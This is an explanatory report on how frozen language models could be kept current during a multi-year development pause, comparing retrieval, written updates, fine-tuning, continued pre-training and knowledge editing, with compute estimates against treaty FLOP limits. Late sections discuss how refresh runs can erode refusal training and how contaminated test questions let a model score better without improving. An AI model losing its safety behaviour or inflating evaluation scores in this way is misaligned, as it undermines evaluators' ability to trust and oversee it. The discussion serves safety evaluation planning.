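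People need retrieval most for facts that change often, but these are also the facts on which models seem least likely to accept what a document says. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's frequency of change predicted resistance to a supplied text more consistently than how well known the fact was. One possible reason is that the training text contains several versions of such facts.

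Walters and colleagues studied how three open-weight models come to give an outdated answer when the current one is in the input. They asked for a footballer's current club, supplied his up-to-date Wikipedia page, and estimated the model's preferred answer at each layer. When Qwen3 8B gave the old club, the new club had ranked higher until the last few layers. When Gemma gave the old club, it had ranked higher throughout. But the input also contained a line naming the old club, so the experiment doesn't show how often stored knowledge alone would override the page.

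Adjusting a single attention head may not reliably make a model favour information in its input over information stored in its weights. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that some heads seem to favour the input and others the weights, but that they can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

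### Updates written as text

People can also write updates for a model to read. A company can keep a file listing the library versions it uses and the steps for running its tests, which its coding agent reads at the start of every session. Library maintainers can write short documentation meant for models. An agent can save notes about what it found and read them in later sessions. All of these methods change only the model's input, so they don't count as training under the draft treaty described earlier.

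Written updates work well for facts ("the filing deadline is now 15 March") and procedures ("run the new checker before submitting"). The model reads them whether or not it suspects that something has changed, so they can also alert it to changes it wouldn't otherwise search for. A short list of changed subjects, with a link for each, could prompt those searches. For software, the list could include settings whose defaults have changed, since these changes cause no error message.

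The files also need upkeep. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a model reading an outdated stored text often repeated the old fact even when the correction was in the same input. Adding a correction at the bottom of a long file is therefore unreliable, and whoever maintains the file should delete the old statement. After several years of a pause, an organisation might have hundreds of these files, written by people who have left, and nobody might be sure which statements are still true.

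Skills are harder than facts to supply as text. Reading a clear description of a new kind of programming does not give a model the practice of writing thousands of programs in it. A 2026 model has already practiced a vast range of tasks, so most new methods will resemble something it has done before. Researchers can test how much a model can do from text alone by using one that has had no practice at all.

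### Models with an early cutoff

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, could learn many language tasks from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. But GPT-3 was trained on a large amount of modern text, which may have included tasks similar to many of these.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, removed most of that possibility by training a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web pages. They showed pairs of old and modern models a few Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, so the old models had to learn programming from the examples.

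The old models did far worse than the modern ones. Every correct program the old models wrote was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Results improved slowly but steadily as the models got larger.

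ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, a model published on Hugging Face, taught talkie by further training instead. The training data was 100,000 transcripts of agents fixing software. Afterwards the model solved 4.48% of the tasks in a version of SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults. A web-trained model given the same extra training solved 5.75%, and the gap is about the size of the variation between runs. Both scores are very low, and nobody has run talkie on this test with examples alone. Still, practice brought a model with no modern background close to its web-trained counterpart, while examples in the input had left the old models far behind.

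These results may not apply directly to a frozen model from 2026. Talkie is small, and its training data included badly scanned books, which Levine and colleagues found make training much less efficient. It is weaker than its twin even on questions that a person in 1930 could have understood. It also has some knowledge of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, so some newer text got into its training data.

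A model with a more strictly enforced cutoff shows the same general weakness. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered later additions out of their training text and even built the fine-tuning answers from words in old books. The model assigned lower probabilities to text about events after 1913 than to text about earlier ones, as expected if the cutoff held. It scored 43.3% on a test of easy school science questions, compared with 77.4% for a modern model about half its size.

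A better test would use training cutoffs a few years apart. Luo and colleagues mention families of small models with a separate version for each year from 2000 to 2024. Researchers could give the 2015 version documents from 2020 and compare it with the 2020 version on the same tasks. The remaining gap would be the part of those five years' progress that documents can't supply.

### The web as a source

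During a pause, frozen models would get most of their new information from the web, so access to it would matter more each year. Website owners can block the programs that collect pages, or charge for access. At present, a publisher that blocks them loses some visibility, and a developer loses some training data. By the fifth year of a pause, a model without access to news sites would know almost nothing about current politics, so publishers could charge more. Statutes, official guidelines and software documentation would be more likely to stay available, because their publishers want people to read them.

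The quality of the index also matters. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with other companies' search tools than with OpenAI's own. Anyone running an open-weight model through a long pause would also need a good search service, with people to keep adding new pages and removing dead ones. The test's answer key went out of date too. Of the errors the researchers found in it, 76% were answers that had since changed, and 10% came from pages that no longer supported the recorded answer.

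Ageing models could also add outdated claims to the web pages they rely on. If a frozen model writes an article in 2030 with a 2026 tax threshold, a search engine may rank it above the government's page from 2029 because its date is newer, and another model may then repeat the old threshold. This closely resembles the old claims with new dates in Hu and colleagues' experiment, except that nobody would have to intend deception. Search engines could give more weight to official sources, and publishers could check figures before posting. These measures would help most with facts that have an official source, and least with product reviews, local news and practical advice, where a frozen model's text is hardest to tell from a person's.

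Retrieval also adds computation to every answer. A question of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) becomes an input of 5,100 tokens if the system adds ten passages of 500 tokens each. An agent processes more, because the input to each step includes everything from the earlier ones. If each of n rounds adds m tokens and the system reprocesses the whole input each time, it processes m × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. Ten rounds of 5,000 tokens come to 275,000 tokens, although the agent has found only 50,000. Systems avoid much of this repeated processing by saving the results for earlier text, but they still have to store those results and use them at each step.

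Hu and colleagues left the largest models out of their test with fixed documents because running it could cost nearly $900 per model. The test has 144 questions, four mixtures of misleading pages and four ways of handling the documents, so each model gives about 2,300 answers. If the estimate covers all of them, each answer costs roughly 40 cents. An ordinary lookup should cost far less, because the test uses unusually long inputs and a high reasoning setting. But under the assumptions in the table above, the share of questions that need newer information rises from 10% in the first year to 55% in the tenth. Even a model that searches only when it has to would then run more than five times as many searches in the tenth year as in the first, for the same number of users.

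## Adding new knowledge through further training

Under the assumptions in the previous section, a frozen model ten years past its cutoff would need newer information for more than half of the questions people ask it. A refresh run can lower that share by adding newer knowledge to the weights. The model can then use that knowledge without searching for it or first recognizing that something may have changed. The three main methods are fine-tuning, continued pre-training and knowledge editing.

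### Three ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a fairly small set of chosen examples, often pairs of questions and answers. A developer might pair "How much can I earn before paying income tax in 2029?" with the new threshold. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the supplied answer more likely. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that a model may pick up the format of the examples, or shortcuts to their answers, so a better test score doesn't prove that it has learned the facts.

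Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, uses fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights unchanged. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two smaller tables. If the original table W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the model uses W + AB, where A has 4,096 rows and r columns and B has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 4, the developer trains 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

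Continued pre-training uses plain text, such as a year of news, research papers and software documentation. It usually adjusts all the weights, in smaller steps than in the first run so that the model forgets less. This gives the model a later knowledge cutoff. If the developer started from a copy saved before post-training, they will need to repeat post-training before the model works as a chatbot.

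Knowledge editing software takes a list of individual facts, estimates which of the model's weights matter most for each one, and changes only those weights. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student working on editing methods, explains why this is hard. After too small a change, the model names Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister only when the question is worded a particular way. After too large a change, it also names him when asked for the prime minister of India.

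### Why reading a fact once is not enough

The previous section described a model that named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Suppose a refresh run includes one article about the change. Training on it makes the article's sentences only slightly more likely, because developers keep each adjustment small to protect everything else in the weights. A user who asks "Who runs PayPal?" isn't using the article's wording, and the weights still reflect many older pages that name Chriss, so the model may still name him. Training on the article repeatedly mainly makes the model better at reproducing it.

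Ordinary pre-training data describes an important event in many ways because hundreds of writers report it in their own words. A developer with only one document can imitate this variety by having a language model restate it as paraphrases, questions, summaries and comparisons, which researchers call synthetic data.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) measured how much the variety matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles containing the answers to 3,449 obscure factual questions, and separately on companies' financial filings. In their method, Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline, then writes a new text using each one. Every method that generated text produced about 4 billion words. The trained models then answered the questions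 without access to the documents.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions correct | Financial questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Documents repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| None, but the right document in the input | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Training on varied text worked almost as well as putting the right article in the input for simple facts, but much worse for the financial questions, many of which need reasoning as well as recall. The question-and-answer text was slightly more likely than the Active Reading text to contain the tested answers, but it repeated its wording more, which is probably why models learned less from it.

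### How many times to restate a document

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) turned 1.3 million tokens of documents into 455 million tokens of training text. The method lists the people and things in each document and has a language model describe how they relate to one another. Training on this text improved a model 80% as much as putting the documents in its input did. Adding more plain rephrasings of the documents soon stopped helping.

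Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, did better by mixing restated documents and question-and-answer pairs in equal parts. Their explanation is that the documents mainly teach facts, while the questions mainly teach the model how to recall them. They estimated that, to match retrieval on questions about 265 stories, a model with 1.7 billion parameters would need 813 times the original text. Models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters would need 177, 142 and 102 times the original text.

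The runs behind those four estimates stopped at 88 million tokens, about 55 times the original, so all four multiples are extrapolations, and the 813 is far beyond the tested range. Larger models tended to need less restating. Frontier models have many times more parameters than any model in the study, so they may need less too, though the study doesn't provide a way to estimate how much less.

*DKL* (2026) reports needing far less text. With question-and-answer text half as long as the training document, its method scored within 2.24% of its result with text four times as long. This shows that the extra text added little, but not that the method can match retrieval with the shorter text.

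Even a hundredfold increase in text is manageable for a small set of important documents. If a country's tax changes for one year came to 2 million tokens, the restated version would be 200 million. A developer couldn't restate a year of the whole web this way, but wouldn't need to for major events, because the web already describes them many times.

Larger collections are also harder to learn. The articles in Lin and colleagues' first test make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers trained on 4 and then 16 times as many articles, accuracy on the same questions fell sharply. They got the model to learn more facts by adjusting its weights in steps 30 times larger. This damaged its other abilities, which they then repaired by mixing in a great deal of general pre-training text.

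They used this recipe on all 6 million articles. The restated text came to 1 trillion tokens, or about 167,000 per article. The model, WikiExpert, was trained on four passes through this text and an equal amount of general text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. Teaching it one encyclopedia therefore took more than half as many tokens as the original training of Llama 3, which used 15 trillion according to *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025). WikiExpert answered 23.5% of a set of obscure questions correctly, up from 7.3% and ahead of a Llama model 50 times its size (17.1%).

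### Training compared with retrieval

Early comparisons strongly favoured retrieval. For *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training cutoffs of the three models they tested. They trained the models on the relevant Wikipedia articles, with and without ten paraphrases of each passage, and compared the results with retrieval from the same articles.

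| Model | Unaided | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Retrieval and training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Training without paraphrases made Llama 2 worse. Models that had trained on the articles also used retrieved passages less well than models that had not.

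Han and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 using hundreds of times more restated text, two newer models and three collections of documents. Retrieval returned the eight most relevant passages for each question.

| Documents | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
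| Medical records and reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records and reports | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial filings | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial filings | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training now beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but by less than five points each time. The interference also disappeared, since combining the two beat retrieval alone every time, by 1.4 to 10.3 points. An operator with a good retrieval system would gain little by replacing it with a refresh run but could gain a moderate amount by using both.

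Because these documents never changed, the comparison favors training more than a pause would. When a drug's maximum dose changes, a hospital can replace one document the same day. A model trained on the old dose keeps it in its weights until the next refresh, which then has to override it. However, the collections had at most 1,367 documents. Retrieval is harder on the open web, so trained knowledge may help more there than the table suggests.

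### New facts and false answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that learning new facts can make a model worse at using facts it already knew. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on separate questions that the new facts couldn't help answer.

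The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. A copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions when the researchers stopped it early, before it had learned most of them. Once it had learned them all, it scored 25.8%. On the questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the same copy went from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the copies, a simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

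accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and u is the share that consists of unknown facts it has learned. A model that learns a set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that learns a set of only unknown facts should score about 29%. Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. Neither helps with updating a model, because the purpose of the run is to teach the model those facts.

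A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), helps to explain the damage. It describes a finding that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts. After learning the name of a new finance minister, for instance, it might give that name for other ministers. The paper also cites evidence that a model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in training. If so, a developer could reduce invented answers by including training examples in which the model declines to answer questions about events after the new cutoff.

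Gekhman and colleagues used only short question-and-answer pairs. Mixing in general text seems to prevent much of the harm. WikiExpert learned from far more new text, yet its score rose from 29.0% to 31.2% on everyday factual questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on trivia. These tests measure correct answers, so they can't show whether the model also makes up more answers when it should decline. Some of Lin and colleagues' weaker runs gave plausible wrong answers. When asked who won an engineering award in 2010, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year.

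### Eleven years of monthly updates

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple and the University of Washington, is the longest test of continued pre-training. It used 114 snapshots of the public web, from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers pre-trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it once for each of the other 113, each time using no text from later snapshots. In the larger version of the test, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens.

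Their main defence against forgetting was replay, mixing older text into each update. In one version, half of each update came from the new month and half was spread equally over all the earlier months. In another, every month so far got the same share, so the newest text made up less and less of each update. They also tried making the adjustments smaller over the years.

For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one roughly every two years, and always tested the most recent one. The table gives perplexity (prediction error, so lower is better) relative to a model trained from scratch on text up to July 2024, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

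| Method | Total tokens | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | 440 billion | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| Half replay | 440 billion | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Half replay, shrinking adjustments | 440 billion | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| Equal share for every month | 440 billion | +0.1% | +4.5% |
| Seven models from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.3% | +3.8% |

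Training only on new text kept the model current but made it forget earlier knowledge. Using old text for half of the training data removed nearly all of the forgetting and left the model only slightly less current. With adjustments that also shrank over time, the updated model matched the seven retrained models on old text and beat them on current text, because a model retrained every two years is often out of date. Updating also took 2.6 times less computing power than retraining.

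That saving applies only if the developer wants a current model throughout. Retraining once, at the end, would have taken 220 billion tokens, half of what the updated model used. With the same total of 220 billion tokens, the updated models were also somewhat worse than the retrained ones. During a pause, though, a developer would already have the starting model and probably couldn't retrain from scratch. Twelve months of updates alone come to 35 billion tokens in the larger version, or 32% of the first pre-training run, and 11% in the smaller version.

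The best amount of replay varied by subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, which predates the first snapshot, because much of the useful text about both was old. It hurt on programming questions and on PyTorch, which came out in 2016, because it kept training the model on text from before PyTorch existed. The same thing could happen with facts. Replaying a 2026 news archive in 2031 helps the model retain its knowledge of history, but it also repeats the names of 2026 ministers who may have left office. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents and filtering the replayed text, but they tested neither.

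Models often performed best on facts from a given month's Wikipedia after training on web text from years later. This fits the earlier finding that models know less about the period just before their training cutoff. A refresh run in 2029 would therefore teach a model the events of 2027 better than those of 2029, and the refreshed model would still need retrieval for the most recent year or two.

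All of these updates left general ability almost unchanged. On a set of 22 standard tasks, the model scored 48.5 before any update and between 48.8 and 50.1 after eleven years of updates. The model trained from scratch on the full period scored 50.6. This is mild evidence that a model's knowledge can be refreshed without making it much more capable, but it comes from models far smaller than any in commercial use.

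### Editing facts one at a time

Early tests of knowledge editing used small sets of facts, many of them invented. Thede and colleagues built a larger test, WikiBigEdit, from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs from February to July 2024, and the researchers applied them in eight batches to five models with around 7 billion parameters.

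Methods that rewrite selected weights (ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT) failed within the first few hundred edits, and the models collapsed. WISE, which leaves the original weights alone and keeps edited copies of some of them, avoided the collapse, but its accuracy fell steadily and was back to the unedited model's level within 10,000 edits. Wikidata changed by more than 100,000 facts a month in this period, so a few hundred edits would cover only a few hours of changes.

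Simple methods did better. A retrieval system that stored the new facts and supplied the two closest to each question got nearly all the questions right in their original wording and 78.6% right when reworded. It at most doubled the time per answer. LoRA adapters learned the first 100,000 or so facts well, but their performance then declined and eventually fell to the original level or below. The researchers fixed this by blending the old and new adapter weights after each batch. The blended adapter learned less at first, but it outperformed the ordinary adapter after about 100,000 facts and forgot little.

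None of the methods, even retrieval, raised accuracy much above its level before the updates on questions whose answers depend on two new facts. For example, a model that has learned that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod should be able to say which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. Retrieval found both facts only 10% of the time, because such questions don't mention the item that links them (here, the iPod). Even when it found both, the models seldom combined them.

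Stanford HAI described the same failure in 2023. After a model was edited to identify Sunak as prime minister, it could still name Boris Johnson's children when asked for the prime minister's. Models that reason step by step, or agents that look up the iPod and then its maker, should do better, but Thede and colleagues tested neither. During a pause, editing looks useful mainly for urgent fixes to a few harmful errors, such as a wrong drug dose, until the next refresh.

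Mitchell suggested combining the methods. Corrections would first go into a separate list that works much like a retrieval system. Periodically, the developer would train a copy of the model to behave like the old model with its list, then start an empty list. A yearly refresh would fit this pattern, with documents covering the current year and training covering earlier years.

### Forgetting, safety training and new evaluations

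Forgetting is the side effect that researchers have studied most, and replay controls it fairly well as long as the developer has the old text. Developers could lose access to that text during a long pause, because licences to use news archives expire and a company might have to delete data. People who refresh an open-weight model usually don't have its original training text, but Han and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used public web collections as a substitute.

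Researchers know less about what refresh runs do to safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A refresh run adjusts the same weights that refusals depend on, and a year of news contains few examples of an assistant refusing anything, so the run does little to preserve that behaviour. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, cites earlier work on how fine-tuning can undo such protections. None of the updating experiments above measured refusals. Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained models that had no safety training, and Han and colleagues tested their models only on questions about the documents.

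A developer could continue pre-training from the copy saved before post-training, then repeat all the post-training. This would avoid weakening the old safety training, but it takes much more work, and a small company refreshing somebody else's model may be unable to do it. The developer could instead train the finished model further while replaying refusals, ordinary conversations and old web text. This should take less work, though these experiments provide no evidence on how well it protects safety behaviour.

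A model has to be tested again after further training, because the earlier tests were of a different set of weights. The new training text could include laboratory methods that make the model more useful to somebody building a weapon. It will probably also include published test questions and discussions of them, so the model could score better on an old test without having improved. Evaluators would therefore need new questions each year.

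Evaluators could save some work by running the same tests on the old and new versions of a model and focusing on the differences. Adapters make this comparison easier because testers can switch them off. But a small refresh can cause a large change in behaviour, so the size of the training run is a poor guide to how much testing the model needs.

### Five yearly refreshes

Small losses compound if each refresh starts from the previous year's model. If each yearly refresh removes a fraction x of some ability and nothing restores it, (1 − x)^5 of the ability remains after five refreshes. A loss of 1% a year leaves 95%, and a loss of 5% a year leaves 77%. If refusal of dangerous requests fell by 5% a year, a developer who compared each model only with the previous year's could accept every refresh and still end up with a model that refuses 23% fewer dangerous requests than the original. Comparing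 every refresh with the first model would catch this.

Another option is to start from the original model every year and train it on everything published since its cutoff. Losses then can't build up from one refresh to the next, and each new model is only one training run away from one that evaluators know well. However, this takes more training. Over five years, refreshing the previous year's model each time takes five years' worth of text in total, while starting again from the original takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The fifth run alone is five times as large as a yearly refresh, which may matter if a rule limits each run separately. Adapters that blend old and new weights are a possible compromise, but the test by Thede and colleagues covered only five months of changes. At the rate they measured, five years would bring more than 6 million changes.

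The updates Li and colleagues tested spanned more than twice the length of a five-year pause, and their results suggest that replay prevents forgetting from building up over many updates. But their models were small, and they measured mostly how well the models predicted text. None of these experiments put a safety-trained model through five yearly refreshes and repeated the safety tests after each one. It is therefore an open question whether repeated safety training fully restores a model's refusals every time or leaves them a little weaker each year.

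Researchers could test this without waiting for a pause. They could start with an open-weight chat model whose training text ends in 2021, because five years of later web text already exist, then refresh it one year at a time, with and without replayed refusals. They could also refresh the original model on all five years of text at once. Running the same safety and knowledge tests on every version would show whether the losses grow.

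## What a refresh run costs, and what else the same computing power can buy

A developer can refresh a model every year only if each run stays within the pause's limit. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates their agreement, and would require developers to declare any run above 10²² FLOP and get it approved. Few proposals are this specific about old models, so these two thresholds are useful reference points.

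### Counting the arithmetic

During training, a chip uses each active weight to predict the next token. It multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to reduce the error. This takes about four more operations per weight, because the chip has to work out how the error depends on the weight itself and also on the signal from the layer before. The total is six:

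FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same rule for training that continues from an existing model. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, which takes more computing power as the text gets longer.

The formula counts active parameters because many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many blocks of weights. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates about 3 × 10²⁴.

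The chip hours are consistent with this estimate. DeepSeek needed 180,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips per trillion tokens, which works out to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or 23% of the H800's peak speed at the low precision DeepSeek used. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training on these chips.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the amount of text that a fixed budget covers. The table shows this amount for DeepSeek-V3, Mistral's Large 4 (October 2026), and a hypothetical model with 1 trillion active parameters. The makers of the strongest closed models don't publish their active parameter counts, so the last row is only a guess at the upper end.

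| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per trillion tokens | Text covered by 10²² FLOP | Text covered by 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 45 billion tokens | 450 billion tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 34 billion tokens | 340 billion tokens |
| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 billion tokens | 17 billion tokens |

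The figure for Large 4 comes from Gerke's *Large 4*. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives 52 billion, which would lower the last entry in that row to about 320 billion tokens.

A run of 10²³ FLOP is cheap. At DeepSeek's efficiency, it takes about 81,000 chip hours, or 40 hours on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. That costs about $160,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip hour. A much smaller cluster could also do it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 H100 chips, the most its draft agreement lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, they would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks.

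### A year of new text

Scientific papers are the easiest new text to count. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, receives roughly 300,000 a year. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, adds about 1.5 million. If an arXiv paper averages 15,000 tokens and a biomedical one 8,000, the yearly totals are 4.5 billion and 12 billion tokens. The biomedical total is on the high side, because many of the papers are behind paywalls and some entries are only short letters.

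Code and web pages are much harder to count, because the total depends on how strictly a developer removes copies, spam and machine-written filler. The table uses assumed yearly totals of 200 billion tokens of usable new code and 1 trillion of usable new web text. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens from many years of writing, so 1 trillion a year is at least the right order of magnitude. The last three columns show the FLOP needed to train on each source once.

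| Source | New tokens a year | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 4.5 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²² |
| Biomedical papers | 12 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 7.2 × 10²² |
| Public code | 200 billion | 4.4 × 10²² | 5.9 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Web text | 1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |

Training on the papers takes so little computing power for the two published models that an error of a factor of two or three in their volume would not matter. The web figure matters more, and the eleven-year updating experiment described earlier provides a rough check on it. In that experiment, a year of monthly updates, including replayed old text, used between 11% and 32% as many tokens as the first pre-training run. The same proportions for DeepSeek-V3 would be 1.6 to 4.7 trillion tokens, or 3.6 ×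 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, all above the 10²³ limit. However, a large model may not need updates in the same proportion as a small one, and the experiment fixed the size of its updates in advance instead of looking for the smallest that worked.

### Refreshes with restated and replayed text

A refresh run seldom uses each new document exactly once. The previous section described two additions: replaying old text to limit forgetting, and restating documents that few other people have written about. If V is the number of new tokens, m the number of times the developer restates them, and ρ the share of the run that is old text, then

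tokens in the run = V × m / (1 − ρ)

If half the run goes to old text, ρ is 0.5 and the cost doubles. A smaller share might be enough for some purposes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* used only 20% of its further training for material the model already knew, which raises the cost by a quarter, but its models were learning artificial arithmetic puzzles.

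The next table gives each run's compute as a multiple of 10²³ FLOP, so anything above 1 breaks the limit. All runs use half replay. The table assumes that a year of new laws and clinical guidelines comes to 50 million tokens, and that a developer who wants only news and reference pages keeps 5% of the usable web text. The five-year columns are for a single run on five years of text.

| Yearly refresh | Tokens in the run | DeepSeek-V3, one year | DeepSeek-V3, five years | 1 trillion active, one year | 1 trillion active, five years |
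|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and guidelines, restated 100 times | 10 billion | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Scientific papers, used once | 33 billion | 0.07 | 0.37 | 2 | 10 |
| Selected news and reference pages | 100 billion | 0.22 | 1.1 | 6 | 30 |
| Scientific papers, restated 10 times | 330 billion | 0.73 | 3.7 | 20 | 99 |
| Public code, used once | 400 billion | 0.89 | 4.4 | 24 | 120 |
| All usable web text | 2 trillion | 4.4 | 22 | 120 | 600 |

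A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could stay under the limit with any one of these yearly refreshes except the whole web, though code comes close. Mistral Large 4 would go over with code, at 1.2. Combining all the others, with the papers restated ten times, would take 1.9 × 10²³. The hypothetical large model could stay under the limit only by refreshing on the laws and guidelines. A cap that lets a medium-sized open model keep up with most of science could leave the most capable models in service with almost no updates.

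Larger models may need fewer restatements, which would narrow this difference. In Han and colleagues' estimates, the multiple fell from 813 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 102 for one with 14 billion. Parameters multiplied by restatements came to about 1,400 billion for both models and 700 to 1,100 billion for the two in between, so the computing needed to teach a document this way was fairly constant, at 4 to 9 × 10¹² FLOP per original token before any replay. If that held for much larger models, 10²³ FLOP would teach a model of any size 12 to 24 billion tokens of new documents, about a year of scientific papers. But the estimates extrapolate from small models on one set of stories, and nobody knows whether the active parameters or the total would count in a mixture of experts.

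Five yearly refreshes stay under the limit more easily than one refresh covering five years. Each yearly code refresh of DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes 0.89 × 10²³ operations. But if inspectors add up all the further training a model has ever had, the second refresh puts the total over the limit.

Writing the restated text also takes computing, though it isn't training. A model uses about two operations per active parameter to generate a token, so if it restates documents for its own refresh, the writing adds up to a third to the computing needed to train on them. Developers would also need trial runs. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A refresh that repeats last year's recipe should need far fewer experiments than a new model.

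A refresh can save more computing power than it uses, because the refreshed model needs fewer lookups. Reading a token of input takes a third as much computing power as training on it, whatever the model's size. Training on 500 billion tokens, as in the five-year run on selected news and reference pages, therefore takes as much as reading 1.5 trillion tokens, or 300 million lookups of 5,000 tokens each. Under the earlier assumptions about mixed use, 37% of questions need newer information five years after the cutoff, and 10% do one year after. If the refresh cut that share from 37% to 10%, a service answering 10 million questions a day would save 2.7 million lookups a day, enough to make up for the training in about 110 days. The same service would need six years to make up for a five-year refresh on all usable web text. Agents read far more than 5,000 tokens per question, so the savings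 would add up faster for them.

### The cost of repeating post-training

Training a model on new text can weaken its old safety training. Repeating all the post-training afterward avoids this, and it would take little computing power for DeepSeek-V3. The model's post-training used 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip hours in its full training run, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if it ran as efficiently as the rest.

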